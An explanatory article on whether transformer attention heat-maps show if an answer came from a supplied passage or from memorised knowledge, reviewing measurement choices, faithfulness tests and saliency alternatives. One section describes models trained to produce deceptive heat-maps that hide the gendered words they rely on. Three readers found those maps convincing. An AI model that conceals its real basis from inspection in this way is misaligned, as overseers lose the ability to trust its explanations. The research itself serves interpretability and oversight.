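# Attention mass as an explanation of model outputs, and when the answer comes from memorised knowledge instead

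## Attention mass, memorised knowledge and what it means to rely on a source

When a user gives a large language model a document and a question, the answer can come from the document or from knowledge stored in the model's weights, the billions of numbers that are set during training and stay fixed while the model runs. Anyone who has to trust the answer would want to know which source it came from.

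Most language models are transformers, which compute attention weights at every step. These weights determine the proportions in which earlier pieces of text feed into the current step, and software can draw them as a heat-map over the document. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes a family of explanation methods that start from such heat-maps, and an extensive debate over whether the weights are suitable for explaining outputs. Analysts often take a large attention mass on a token as evidence that the token mattered, a habit that *Contribution Weights* (Cunningham and Cirone, 2026) criticises.

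Suppose a user supplies a passage saying that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, and asks which city the tower is in. The model answers "Paris", and the attention heat-map is bright over the passage. But the model would very probably have answered "Paris" without the passage. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that an answer's agreement with a document does not show that the document caused it. If the user then edits the passage to put the tower in Rome, a model relying on the passage would answer "Rome", while one relying on memorised knowledge would still answer "Paris". The heat-map may look much the same as before.

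### The parts of a transformer

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In the design presented in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), each layer contains an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a feed-forward part, which processes each position separately.

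The attention part consists of several heads that run side by side. Each head multiplies the vector at the current position by a learned matrix to get a query. With two further matrices it makes a key and a value from the vector at every position up to and including the current one. The dot product of the query with a key gives that position a score, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into weights:

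$$a_{t,j} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{i \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})}$$

Here $q_t$ is the query at position $t$, $k_j$ is the key at position $j$, and $d$ is the number of entries in each. The weight $a_{t,j}$ lies between 0 and 1, and the weights of one head at one position sum to 1. The head's output is the weighted sum of the value vectors, $\sum_j a_{t,j} v_j$, so the weight determines how much of a token's value vector the head adds to its output.

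Because of the division, each token's weight depends on the other tokens' scores. Three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0 get weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Add a fourth token with a score of 2, and the weight on the top token falls to 0.40, even though its key and the query haven't changed. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, uses this arithmetic to explain why models fail on some long prompts: a thousand low-scoring tokens hardly enlarge the denominator, but a handful of near-copies of the evidence can halve the weight on the evidence. Memorised knowledge has no token in the prompt, so it adds nothing to the denominator, and the weights sum to 1 whether or not the model has memorised the answer.

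Every head adds its output to a running vector at its position, called the residual stream. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes it as the only channel through which the parts of a transformer communicate across layers and positions. The feed-forward layer (also called an MLP) passes this vector through two learned matrices with a non-linear function between them, then adds the result back to the stream. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains a common reading of this step as a memory look-up, in which columns of the first matrix detect patterns and rows of the second supply the content for each pattern. Much of the model's memorised factual content enters the residual stream through the feed-forward layers.

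After the last layer, one more matrix converts the residual stream at the final position into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary, and another softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Since every component only adds to the stream, the logit of an answer such as "Paris" splits into a sum, if one treats the model's normalisation steps as fixed:

$$\text{logit}(\text{Paris}) = \sum_{\text{heads}} (\text{head's contribution}) + \sum_{\text{layers}} (\text{feed-forward contribution}) + (\text{starting vector's contribution})$$

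An attention map covers only the heads' part of this sum, and it shows the proportions of the mixture but not its content. The heads' part and the feed-forward part aren't fully separate, because a feed-forward layer also works on the output of earlier heads. Still, the division shows where a memorised answer can enter without changing the weights that a heat-map displays.

### How to measure the attention on a passage

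A head gives one weight per token, a passage has hundreds of tokens, and a model has many heads: Mistral-7B, a mid-sized open model, has 1,024. To put a single number on the attention to a source, researchers add and average. Let $S$ be the set of positions that the source occupies, $t$ the position from which one measures, and $H$ a chosen set of heads, each with a layer number $l$ and a number $h$ within the layer. The attention mass on $S$ from position $t$ is

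$$M_t(S) = \frac{1}{|H|} \sum_{(l,h) \in H} \; \sum_{j \in S} a^{(l,h)}_{t,j}$$

The inner sum is the share of one head's attention that falls on the source, and the outer sum averages that share over the chosen heads. The result lies between 0 and 1. The formula does not specify which heads to choose or where to measure, and published methods differ a good deal.

Attention mass can be measured in different ways, and two methods could give quite different masses for the same model and prompt. Liu hides a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" among other text, selects the eight heads that attend most to that sentence without the surrounding text, and measures from the last token of the prompt. *InfoMem* (2026) uses all heads of the final layer and averages over every token of the correct answer. *G-IdiomAlign* (2026) averages over layers, heads and a set of positions in the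 generated text. *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA* (2026) measures from the first answer token and leaves out the first layer and the last few.

Measured attention mass can differ by an order of magnitude between layers. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026) reports that head-averaged attention on a block of trained vectors, which replaced a written instruction in the prompt, was 0.252 in layer 7 and 0.021 in the final layer. Averaging over heads can also hide differences between them. In a small four-head transformer in *Transformers as Measure-Theoretic Associative Memory* (2026), two heads put nearly all their attention on tokens whose tag matched the query, another attended more to tokens with the opposite tag, and the last attended almost equally to both. The average over the four shows only a bias towards matching tokens. Selecting heads avoids this dilution, but the level of attention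 is then uninformative about the model as a whole. Liu's heads put between 0.51 and 0.77 of their attention on the evidence in short prompts, but Liu had picked them for doing so. Changes in the level from one prompt to another are more informative.

A long source can receive a large attention mass even when each of its tokens gets little attention. Suppose a passage makes up 900 of a prompt's 1,000 tokens and receives a mass of 0.45, nearly half of all attention. If every token received the same weight, 0.001, the passage would get 0.90. Its tokens instead average 0.0005 each, while the other 100 tokens average 0.0055, eleven times as much. A common correction is to divide the mass by the number of tokens, as *From Noise to Diversity* (2026) does, or by the mass expected under uniform attention. *Automatic or Controlled?* (2026) calls the second result the attention ratio, which here is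 0.45/0.90 = 0.5.

The total measures how much of the heads' mixture comes from the passage, and the ratio shows whether the heads favour passage tokens over others, so neither is the one correct number. Both would stay the same if the word "Paris" alone took 0.30 and the remaining 899 tokens shared 0.15, even though the weight would be spread very differently. *InfoMem* therefore includes a second score, the largest weight on any one token of the source.

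Attention sinks complicate the count further. A sink is a token, often the very first, that receives a large share of attention while carrying little of the input's content. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) treats the sink as another competitor in the softmax, so attention on it leaves less for other tokens. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) argues that mass on a sink does not amount to reading. Suppose the first token in the example above is a sink with a weight of 0.50. If we exclude it and rescale the remaining weights to sum to 1, the passage holds 0.45/0.50 = 0.90 of the attention with 900 of the 999 remaining tokens. The ratio rises from 0.5 to 1.0, so the passage now gets its even share of attention instead of half of it. Liu keeps the sink in the count. A mass of 0.45 means little unless its author states the heads, layers, measuring position,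 source length and treatment of sinks.

### Memorised knowledge and reliance

*Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) separates parametric knowledge, which a model learns in training and stores in its parameters, or weights, from contextual knowledge, which a passage supplies when the question is asked. Researchers can't list everything a model has memorised, so they question it without the source. The distribution over answers that the model then gives is its parametric prior. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) counts a model as knowing an entity if it can recall the entity with the passage withheld, and tests this in three prompt formats.

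A prompt contains a knowledge conflict when its source gives a different answer from the one the model memorised, such as Rome instead of Paris. Yu and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, on 113 questions it had answered from memory. When given a passage that agreed with its memorised answer, the model repeated that answer 99.1% of the time. When given a minimally edited passage that contradicted it, the model followed the passage in 63.7% of cases, kept to the memorised answer in 31.0%, and gave some other answer in the rest. This split was almost undetectable in the outputs when the passages agreed with memory.

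Some researchers classify answers by content alone. *Lost-in-the-Later* (2025) classifies a claim as contextual if the prompt's text entails it and as parametric otherwise. "Paris" therefore counts as contextual if the passage mentions Paris, even if the model would have given that answer without the passage. The rule is practical for long answers with many separate claims, but it measures how much the answer overlaps with the prompt rather than whether the model relied on it.

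Reliance, by contrast, is how much the answer would change if the source or the memorised fact were changed or removed. It depends on which change is made. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.97 with no passage, 0.99 with the Paris passage and 0.20 with the Rome passage. Removing the Paris passage lowers the probability of "Paris" by only 0.02, so the model hardly needed the passage to give that answer. Editing the passage to say Rome lowers it by 0.79, so the answer depends strongly on what the passage says. If someone could erase the memorised fact, the model might still say "Paris" because the passage says so. When two sources are each enough to produce the answer, removing only one shows very little about how much the model relies on it.

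Faithfulness is a property of explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful when it accurately represents the reasoning process behind a prediction, and plausible when it convinces people. One property can occur without the other. They imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would do better with this system, since sensible-looking highlights go with correct answers, yet the highlights reflect nothing about how the model decided. For the same reason Jacovi and Goldberg want human judgement kept out of tests of faithfulness: people can only judge plausibility. They also ask for a graded notion, because any explanation simplifies and someone will always find a case where it fails. (In work on hallucination "faithfulness"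 often means that the output agrees with the input, as *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) points out. That is a different property.)

On this view a heat-map is a claim that some parts of the input mattered more than others. One can test it by ablation, which means removing or blanking a token, a head or a layer to see how the output changes. If the claim is right, erasing the tokens that the map ranks highest should change the prediction, and erasing those it ranks lowest should not. Inside the network, as Ferrando and colleagues explain, one can overwrite an activation (any intermediate vector) with zeros or with its average over many prompts. Activation patching replaces it with its value from another run. In the Eiffel Tower case, one would run the model on both versions of the passage, copy one head's output from the Rome run into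 the Paris run, and see whether the answer moves towards Rome. If it does, that output carried some of the passage's content.

Khan, P and Shaik (2026), in *Deneb-Vritra*, compared attention mass with the effect of blocking attention. In a model that chooses among named options, they blocked attention from each option's marker token to the option's name and checked where in the network this changed the choice. Attention mass tracked the effect well across layers, with a rank correlation of 0.73, but the correlation across heads was only 0.01. Attention mass was therefore useful for finding the layers that mattered but not the heads within them, at least in this one architecture on synthetic questions.

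Interventions have their own faults. Overwriting can push a network into states that it never reaches in normal use, and later components sometimes compensate for the damage. In Liu's experiments with prompts of 32,000 tokens, hiding irrelevant filler from attention while keeping its positions lowered a small model's accuracy by 46 points, but leaving the same filler visible did not lower it at all. Anyone who saw only the masked result might conclude that the model had relied on the filler.

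### Attention and reliance in the Eiffel Tower case

These terms give four combinations for the example. In the table, the model counts as relying on the passage if its answer changes to Rome when someone changes Paris to Rome there.

| | High reliance: the answer changes to Rome | Low reliance: the answer stays Paris |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High attention mass on the passage | The map credits the passage, correctly | The map credits the passage, wrongly |
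| Low attention mass on the passage | The map passes over the passage, wrongly | The map passes over the passage, correctly |

Attention and reliance should match most often when the model can't answer from memory. Liu's four-digit codes are invented, so a model can get them only from the prompt. In that test, the logarithm of the inverse attention mass on the evidence explained 35 to 58% of the variance in how far the log-probability of the right code dropped. Liu calls this result predictive, not causal. In the Eiffel Tower example, the model could also draw on memorised knowledge.

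High attention with low reliance misleads people into trusting the passage too much. Suppose a passage has been edited to say "Rome" instead of "Paris". The heads copy "Rome" from the passage and add 3 to its logit, but the feed-forward layers add 5 to "Paris", so the model answers "Paris". If the feed-forward layers had added only 1, the model would have answered "Rome" with the same attention weights. With the unedited passage, the reader couldn't tell from the output that the model had relied little on the passage, because the answer would match the passage and the attention map would highlight it.

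A model can also attend to the right place without making proper use of what is there. *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (2026) reports on a test with lists of letters in which models sometimes missed a true match. In 41 to 57% of those misses, the outputs of the most important heads already pointed to the wrong answer even though their attention was on the correct line. *Warranted Attention* (2026) notes that a passage can attract attention just by sharing many words with the question, even if it isn't useful.

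When attention is low but reliance is high, a reader may make the opposite mistake of dismissing a passage that decided the answer. Attention can appear low when only a few heads attend to the passage and averaging them with hundreds of others hides their contribution. It can also appear low when information from the passage reaches the final position through another token. The question comes after the passage, so in an early layer a head at the word "Tower" in the question can copy "Rome" from the passage into the residual stream at that position. In a later layer, the final position attends to "Tower" and copies "Rome" from it. An attention map for the final position then shows attention to the question and little to the passage, although the passage supplied the answer.

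*Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) analyses a small transformer, trained on a problem in number theory, that showed both mismatches. The input position for the prime 11 was among the two that received the most attention, but it was not among the ten with the largest effect under patching. The position for the prime 31 had the largest effect but received almost no attention. The transformer was not a language model and had no passage to read, so this result does not show how common the mismatches are in question answering. The attention maps correctly indicated that prime positions mattered more than others, but not which primes mattered most.

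## Experiments on whether attention explains predictions

Most direct tests of attention as an explanation date from 2019 and 2020. They are now of historical interest because researchers ran them mainly on small text classifiers, not large generative models. A typical classifier took a film review as input and gave the probability that it was positive. A recurrent network called a BiLSTM processed the words in both directions, carrying a running state along, so the state $h_t$ at each position held information about surrounding words as well as its own. A single attention layer gave each state a weight $\alpha_t$, and the prediction depended only on the weighted sum $\sum_t \alpha_t h_t$.

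Such a model has one set of attention weights per prediction, so researchers can draw a heat-map without choosing heads, layers or a measuring position. The dispute was over whether the heat-map is unique, meaning that no very different heat-map could go with the same prediction, and whether it is faithful to what the prediction depended on or only plausible to people. A faithful explanation need not be unique. For example, if a review contains two damning sentences, each enough for a negative verdict, a heat-map could correctly highlight either.

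### Comparing and rearranging the weights

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, trained BiLSTM models on seven classification datasets, including film reviews, news articles and hospital discharge notes, as well as on question answering and on judging whether one sentence follows from another. For each test example, they ranked the words by attention weight and compared this ranking with two others. One used gradients, which measure how much the output changes when a word's input changes slightly, here with the attention weights held fixed. The other, leave-one-out, used how much the output changed when a word was deleted and the model was run again.

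Jain and Wallace measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which compares how two rankings order each pair of words. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The average correlation between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across datasets and classes, and the average correlation between attention and leave-one-out ranged from 0.05 to 0.44. When they replaced the BiLSTM with a simple encoder that processes each word separately, the correlation with gradients rose to between 0.48 and 0.84. They suspect that the correlations were lower with the BiLSTM because it mixes information between words. The state at "movie" may already contain the effect of "waste" a few words earlier, but the heat-map shows that state's weight on "movie".

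This comparison is only indirect evidence against the claim that attention is faithful, since neither gradients nor leave-one-out perfectly measures what mattered. Jain and Wallace concede this, and also that many irrelevant words could lower τ. They reply that such noise should lower τ equally for every comparison, yet gradients and leave-one-out agreed with each other better than attention agreed with leave-one-out, by more than 0.2 on average. The reply is good for these models. But Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, cites later work by Neely and colleagues that found little correlation among a range of attribution methods. If the methods generally disagree, attention's low agreement with one of them doesn't show which is at fault.

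In the next experiment, Jain and Wallace kept the states $h_t$ fixed, shuffled the attention weights at random 100 times per example, and recorded the median change in the output probabilities. In one negative film review, the median change was 0.006. Across the datasets they found many examples where a few words held most of the attention and shuffling still made little difference.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a review has three states, which would add 2.0, 1.9 and 2.1 to the score for "negative" if each had all the attention. Weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 give a score of 2.00, or a probability of 0.881. Swapping the first and last weights gives a score of 2.07, or a probability of 0.888. The heat-map now highlights a different state, but the prediction has barely changed because the states all carry much the same information.

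Jain and Wallace also searched for the attention weights that differed most from the original ones while leaving the prediction nearly unchanged. For classification, they allowed the probabilities to shift by at most 0.01. They measured the difference between two sets of weights by the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and can't exceed about 0.69. For many examples, the search found weights whose divergence from the originals was close to that maximum. In the negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the weights found by the search highlighted "was", but the model predicted a 0.01 probability that the review was positive with either set.

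Jain and Wallace treat positive cases in the diabetes dataset as an exception. In these cases, a few words in the discharge note are strong evidence of the diagnosis, and moving attention away from them changed the prediction considerably. This is also the classification case most like looking up a fact in a passage, where the answer appears in one place and the rest of the text can't substitute for it.

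The adversarial search shows that, for many predictions, the model's attention weights are not the only possible explanation. It is much weaker evidence against faithfulness, because the model never produced the adversarial weights and, as Jain and Wallace note, its attention layer might be unlikely to produce them. Shuffling the weights shows only that many predictions didn't depend on where the attention fell.

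### Removing the most attended items

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested faithfulness by setting chosen attention weights to zero, rescaling the others to sum to 1, and checking whether the predicted class changed. This ablation erased states at the attention layer and left the original words alone, so it tested only whether attention ranks its immediate inputs correctly. They describe this as the lowest standard attention might be expected to meet. Their classifiers sorted questions by topic and reviews by star rating, with five or ten classes. Some attended to words and others to whole sentences.

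Removing the most attended item usually affected the output more than removing a random one, but the difference was often tiny, even when the two items' attention weights differed by 0.4. In the recurrent models that attended to sentences, neither removal changed the predicted class in 84 to 90% of cases. This alone doesn't show that attention weights fail to explain predictions, since a question about sport may mention the sport in several sentences, any of which would be enough to predict the class.

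To deal with such redundancy, Serrano and Smith removed items one at a time, from the top of a ranking down, until the decision flipped. If this takes ten removals with the attention ranking and three with another ranking, the attention ranking must have placed less important items ahead of those three. This is a better test than a correlation because it does not assume that the other ranking is correct. They compared attention with a random order, with gradients taken with respect to the attention weights, and with the product of gradient and weight.

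The attention ranking often needed fewer removals than a random order to flip a decision, but the gradient ranking did better. In all 16 models with an encoder, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than attention at least 1.6 times as often as the reverse. In ten of the 16, it needed fewer for more than half of the test examples. Many decisions also flipped only after many removals. Some models attended to hundreds of words at once, and flipping a decision could require removing words with tiny weights, so even a correct list of the words responsible would have been too long to serve as an explanation.

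When Serrano and Smith took the encoder away, so that attention worked directly on the word vectors, far fewer removals were needed to change the prediction, and attention did about as well as gradients or better. Results for an encoder that used only a few neighbouring words fell in between. This fits Jain and Wallace's result with a simple encoder and suggests that attention ranks words poorly when earlier layers have already spread each word's content across other positions. Of the experiments on ordinarily trained models, this one gives the most direct evidence against the faithfulness of attention, though Serrano and Smith conclude only that attention is a noisy predictor of importance.

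### Whether the learned weights are informative

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but disputed the adversarial ones. They objected that Jain and Wallace had set the attention weights by hand, even though the component that produces them is trained together with the rest of the model. Jain and Wallace had also run a separate search for each example. An average film review in the data has 179 tokens, so the search could adjust 179 weights to match a single probability, and it is unsurprising that it found alternatives that gave the same prediction. The existence of another pattern also doesn't show that the learned one is uninformative. Wiegreffe and Pinter hold that attention offers one explanation among possibly several, and that requiring an explanation to be exclusive, as Jain and Wallace did, is appropriate only for some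 purposes.

Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests and ran them on two-class BiLSTM classifiers. The simplest test froze the attention weights at a uniform value and trained the rest of the model as usual. On the two news datasets, this lowered the F1 score by less than 0.01, where F1 combines precision and recall and is 1 for perfect classification. They dropped these datasets because attention was hardly needed for the tasks, and shuffling unneeded weights proves little about attention elsewhere.

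They then trained eight models that differed only in their random starting values, to see how much attention weights vary without any adversary. On short film-review sentences the weights were fairly stable. On negative cases in the diabetes data they varied a lot from run to run, which makes the wide divergence of the adversarial weights there less impressive.

Another test imposed the attention weights from a trained BiLSTM on a simpler network that processes each word without seeing its neighbours. If the weights pick out words that matter for the task, the simple network should do better with them than with uniform weights.

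The last test replaced the search over single examples with a complete adversarial model, trained on the whole dataset to match the predictions of the original while keeping its attention weights far away. Its loss was

$$\text{TVD}(\hat y_a, \hat y_b) - \lambda \, \text{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

where $a$ stands for the adversary and $b$ for the original model. TVD is the distance between the two predictions, KL is a measure of how far the attention weights diverge, and $\lambda$ sets how much the divergence counts. Such adversaries exist. On full-length film reviews one of them reached an F1 of 0.905, against 0.902 for the original, with an average Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.615 out of 0.69. Wiegreffe and Pinter then imposed the adversaries' weights on the simple network as well. The table gives F1 scores.

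| Dataset | BiLSTM, learned attention | BiLSTM, uniform attention | Simple network, uniform weights | Simple network, BiLSTM's weights | Simple network, adversary's weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Film reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |
| Review sentences | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |

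The learned weights helped the simple network on every dataset, by a wide margin for diabetes. With the adversarial weights, the network performed worse than with uniform weights on both sets of reviews. The adversarial weights did no harm on anaemia, but there they differed less from the original weights. So the learned attention contains information about which words matter for the task, and the adversarial heat-maps aren't equally good alternatives.

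The simple network's success shows that the highlighted words are useful to a model that sees only those words, but it does not show that the BiLSTM relied on them. The adversarial BiLSTM classified film reviews just as well with attention on words that were of little use to the simple network, presumably because its states already contained evidence from elsewhere in the review. Wiegreffe and Pinter similarly regard attention as a reasonable source of plausible explanations, but say that their adversarial models should make anyone looking for the one faithful explanation cautious.

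### Training a model to hide the words it uses

An adversarial heat-map may look odd enough to arouse suspicion. In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) trained models to produce heat-maps that would look normal except for leaving out certain words. In one task, a model read a short biography and classified the person as a surgeon or another kind of physician. The researchers had removed some of the female surgeons and male non-surgeons from the data, so gendered words such as "she" and "Mr." helped predict the answer. They wanted the model to use those words while its heat-map left them out.

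Their method adds a penalty of $-\lambda \log(1-m)$ to the training loss, where $m$ is the attention mass on the forbidden words. The logarithmic term is 0.01 at a mass of 0.01, 0.69 at 0.5 and 4.6 at 0.99, so moving attention to other words lowers the penalty. The penalty applies only to attention, so the model can still use the forbidden words in any other way.

Pruthi and colleagues tested recurrent models and BERT, a transformer with 12 layers of 12 heads each. In every layer of BERT, they blocked attention between the forbidden words and all other words, so that the forbidden words couldn't pass their content to the others. Only the position BERT classifies from could attend to both groups. The table shows results with $\lambda = 0.1$, and the attention mass for BERT is an average over heads.

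| Task and model | Accuracy without the forbidden words | Accuracy, ordinary training | Mass on forbidden words | Accuracy with penalty | Mass with penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Occupation, BiLSTM | 93.3% | 96.4% | 50.3% | 96.4% | 0.08% |
| Gender of the person described, BERT | 72.8% | 100% | 80.8% | 99.9% | below 0.001% |
| Review sentiment with an irrelevant sentence added, BERT | 50.4% | 90.8% | 59.0% | 90.9% | below 0.01% |
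| The same sentiment task, BiLSTM | 49.1% | 76.9% | 77.7% | 60.6% | 0.04% |

The gender task is the clearest demonstration. Pruthi and colleagues had assigned the labels by the pronouns in the text, and models trained without pronouns got at most 72.8% right, so a model with 99.9% accuracy must be using the pronouns, whatever its attention weights. The penalty sometimes reduced performance. The BiLSTM lost much of its accuracy on sentiment, where the forbidden words were the entire review. In English-to-German translation, cutting the attention mass on the matching source words from 20.6% to 1.1% lowered the BLEU score, a measure of translation quality, from 24.4 to 20.6. Removing attention altogether lowered it to 14.9.

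The models worked around the penalty in several ways. A BiLSTM could move the information to neighbouring positions before attention was applied. When the researchers set the attention on pronouns to exactly zero after training, the BiLSTM still identified gender correctly over 99% of the time. A simpler model without a recurrent encoder dropped to about 50% in the same test, so it had depended on the tiny weights that remained, which it offset with much longer vectors for the pronouns. A weight of 0.01 on a vector of length 50 adds as much to the sum as a weight of 0.5 on a vector of length 1. Measures that combine the weight with the length of the vector could detect this, but a map of the weights alone cannot.

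Pruthi and colleagues also showed three graduate students heat-maps from the occupation task, with 50 examples for each of three models. The students judged that gender had influenced 66% of the predictions from the model with ordinary attention and none from the penalised model, although both models used gender and were about 96% accurate. They also rated how well the highlighted words captured each model's reasons, giving ordinary attention 3.00 out of 4 and the penalised model 2.67. Heat-maps from Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversarial method scored 1.00 because most of them put all the attention on one uninformative word.

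The study had only three readers, though they agreed almost perfectly. They found the misleading attention maps nearly as convincing as the ordinary ones, so a map's plausibility is not evidence that it is faithful. The experiment also shows that a model can rely heavily on words to which it gives almost no attention. The researchers trained the models to do this, so the experiment can't show how often ordinary training produces the same result.

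### Saliency methods as a replacement

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, proposed that researchers stop using attention to explain predictions. They observed that most of the debate was about finding the input words most relevant to a prediction, and that the implied user was a developer, who needs a faithful explanation more than an appealing one. Input saliency methods were designed for this task. They score each input word by following its effect all the way to the output, whereas an attention weight describes one point in the computation, after the states have already mixed information from different words. Researchers were even judging attention by its agreement with gradients, so they could have used the gradients instead.

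The simplest saliency methods need one backward pass through the network, whereas occlusion methods ablate one word at a time. Bastings and Filippova distinguish sensitivity, which is how much the output would change if the input changed, from saliency, which is how much the actual input contributed. For an output $f = 3x_1 + 0.1x_2$ with $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 10$, the gradients are 3 and 0.1. Multiplying each gradient by its input gives 0 and 1. The output is more sensitive to $x_1$, but all of its value here comes from $x_2$.

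Bastings and Filippova did not endorse a particular saliency method, and they listed several faults in these methods. Blanking out a word, like other ablations, can put the network in a situation it wasn't trained on. Some saliency methods give unintuitive results, and a score for each word doesn't show how words interact. They also accepted that attention could be useful in other ways, such as helping people finish a task faster.

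In *The Fragile Truth of Saliency* (2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested seven saliency methods on large language models. They hid a made-up password in a long irrelevant text, asked the model for it, checked that the answer was correct, and then applied each method to that answer. They measured the hit ratio, which is the share of the total score that falls on the system instructions, the sentence with the password, and the question. Everything else is filler and should score close to zero.

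On Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, the relevant parts made up 7.5% of a 1,000-token prompt and 1.88% of a 4,000-token one, so a method that scored all tokens equally would get those percentages. Gradient times input got 12.2% at 1,000 tokens and 1.68% at 4,000, where it was slightly below this baseline. The size of the gradient alone got 11.5% and 2.28%. AtMan, which perturbs attention and measures the effect on the output, and AT2, which learns how to attribute outputs from attention, both scored above the two gradient methods at every length. But even AT2 fell from 21.2% to 6.62%. Zhang and colleagues' method, which finds the adjustment to each token's attention score that makes the answer most probable, got 41.8% and 18.8%.

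Part of this collapse comes from the measure, because a little noise on each of thousands of filler tokens adds up. Dividing the hit ratio by the equal-scores baseline removes that effect, just as the attention ratio corrects attention mass for length. Between 1,000 and 4,000 tokens, the quotient for AT2 rises from 2.8 to 3.5, so the method favoured the relevant tokens slightly more in the longer prompt. The quotient for gradient times input falls from 1.6 to 0.9, so that method did fail in the longer prompt, even after the correction.

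Another experiment by Zhang and colleagues suggests that gradient scores can rank tokens usefully even when they would make a very noisy heat-map. They deleted the lowest-scoring half of the tokens in a question-answering test and measured how accurately the model answered from the rest. Qwen3-14B still answered 79.6% of the questions correctly when tokens were scored by the size of the gradient, compared with 45.5% when all tokens had equal scores. With 90% of the tokens deleted, the figures were 41.0% and 3.6%.

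This weakens Bastings and Filippova's case for gradients as a readily available alternative that needs little compute, since in long prompts gradients don't reliably pick out the sentence that supplied the answer. Their case against using attention as an explanation still stands, because none of the seven methods was plain attention mass. AtMan's success depends on perturbing attention, and AT2's depends on learning from it.

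Even accurate maps of this kind may not help users. Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, divided 180 people into nine groups and had them study a network that identifies birds in photographs. Groups that saw highlighted regions of the image trusted the network no more, and predicted its behaviour no better, than a group that saw no explanation. Explanations did help when they named concepts that mattered to the network or described changes that would have led to a different answer. Despite the paper's title, the highlighted regions came from saliency methods such as Grad-CAM, and the network was convolutional, so the study tested whether heat-maps are useful to people and did not test attention weights.

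### From classifiers to generative models

Some causes of the negative results also exist in large language models. Transformers mix information between positions before later layers use it, and their heads copy vectors of different sizes. But the effects are unlikely to be the same size, because the classifiers' whole prediction went through one weighted sum, whereas a generative transformer has hundreds of heads that add to the residual stream. Shuffling one head's attention weights might change nothing because other heads supply the same information, and a test on one layer doesn't show what the layers below have done. Serrano and Smith named multiple heads, self-attention and lower layers as cases they hadn't tested.

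Serrano and Smith's test is also not meaningful when the output is a word from a large vocabulary. Moving from one star rating to another on a five-point scale is a substantial change, but almost any disturbance might turn "large" into "big". They say that language models would need a different threshold for what counts as a change.

The choice of tasks may have made attention look like a worse explanation than it would be in a model that must find something in a document. Bastings and Filippova report the objection that attention matters little in classifying a single text, whereas a translation model gets much worse with uniform weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter noticed a similar difference in Jain and Wallace's results, where shuffling the weights changed the output much more in question answering over news articles, the most open-ended task, than in the others.

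Those news questions still differ from the Eiffel Tower case because the dataset replaces the names of people and places with anonymous labels. The answer is always one of the labels in the article, so a model can't answer from facts it has learned about those people and places. In the sentiment task of Pruthi and colleagues, a model that wasn't given the review was right about half the time, no better than guessing. The experiments compared some words of the input with others and didn't need to test whether the input as a whole was necessary.

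A large language model may already have memorised the answer, and even a heat-map that correctly ranked every word of the passage by importance would not reveal that. Serrano and Smith encountered a small version of this problem. For some examples, the classifier's decision stayed the same even after they removed every item and gave it a vector of zeros, because the class it chose for an empty input happened to match its original choice. They excluded those examples because no ranking could be tested on them.

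## Why a large attention weight can carry little information

The models that Pruthi and colleagues trained could rely on a pronoun while giving it almost no attention, partly because a long vector made up for a tiny weight. Ordinary language models often do the opposite, giving one token most of a head's attention even though it adds very little to the head's output. An attention map can't reveal this because it omits the length and direction of the vector that the head copies from the token. A map of a late layer can also mislead because the vector at each position has by then taken in content from other positions, so it may hold much more than the word printed there.

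### From attention weights to a head's output

The value vector at position $j$, $x_j W_V$, has fewer entries than the residual-stream vector $x_j$ from which the matrix $W_V$ makes it, so a second matrix, $W_O$, converts it back to the full width. The conversion is linear, so it makes no difference whether the head converts each value vector and then adds them up, or adds them up first. The output of one head at position $t$ is therefore

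$$o_t = \sum_{j \le t} a_{t,j}\,\tilde v_j, \qquad \tilde v_j = x_j W_V W_O$$

where $\tilde v_j$ is the projected value vector. The softmax limits the weights but not the length of $\tilde v_j$.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring a token's contribution to the output by the length (norm) of its weighted vector, $\|a_{t,j}\tilde v_j\|$, instead of by $a_{t,j}$ alone. They applied this measure to BERT, using 992 pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs. Within a head, the lengths of the projected value vectors typically varied by about 22% around their mean. In the most variable head, the longest was 13 times as long as the shortest.

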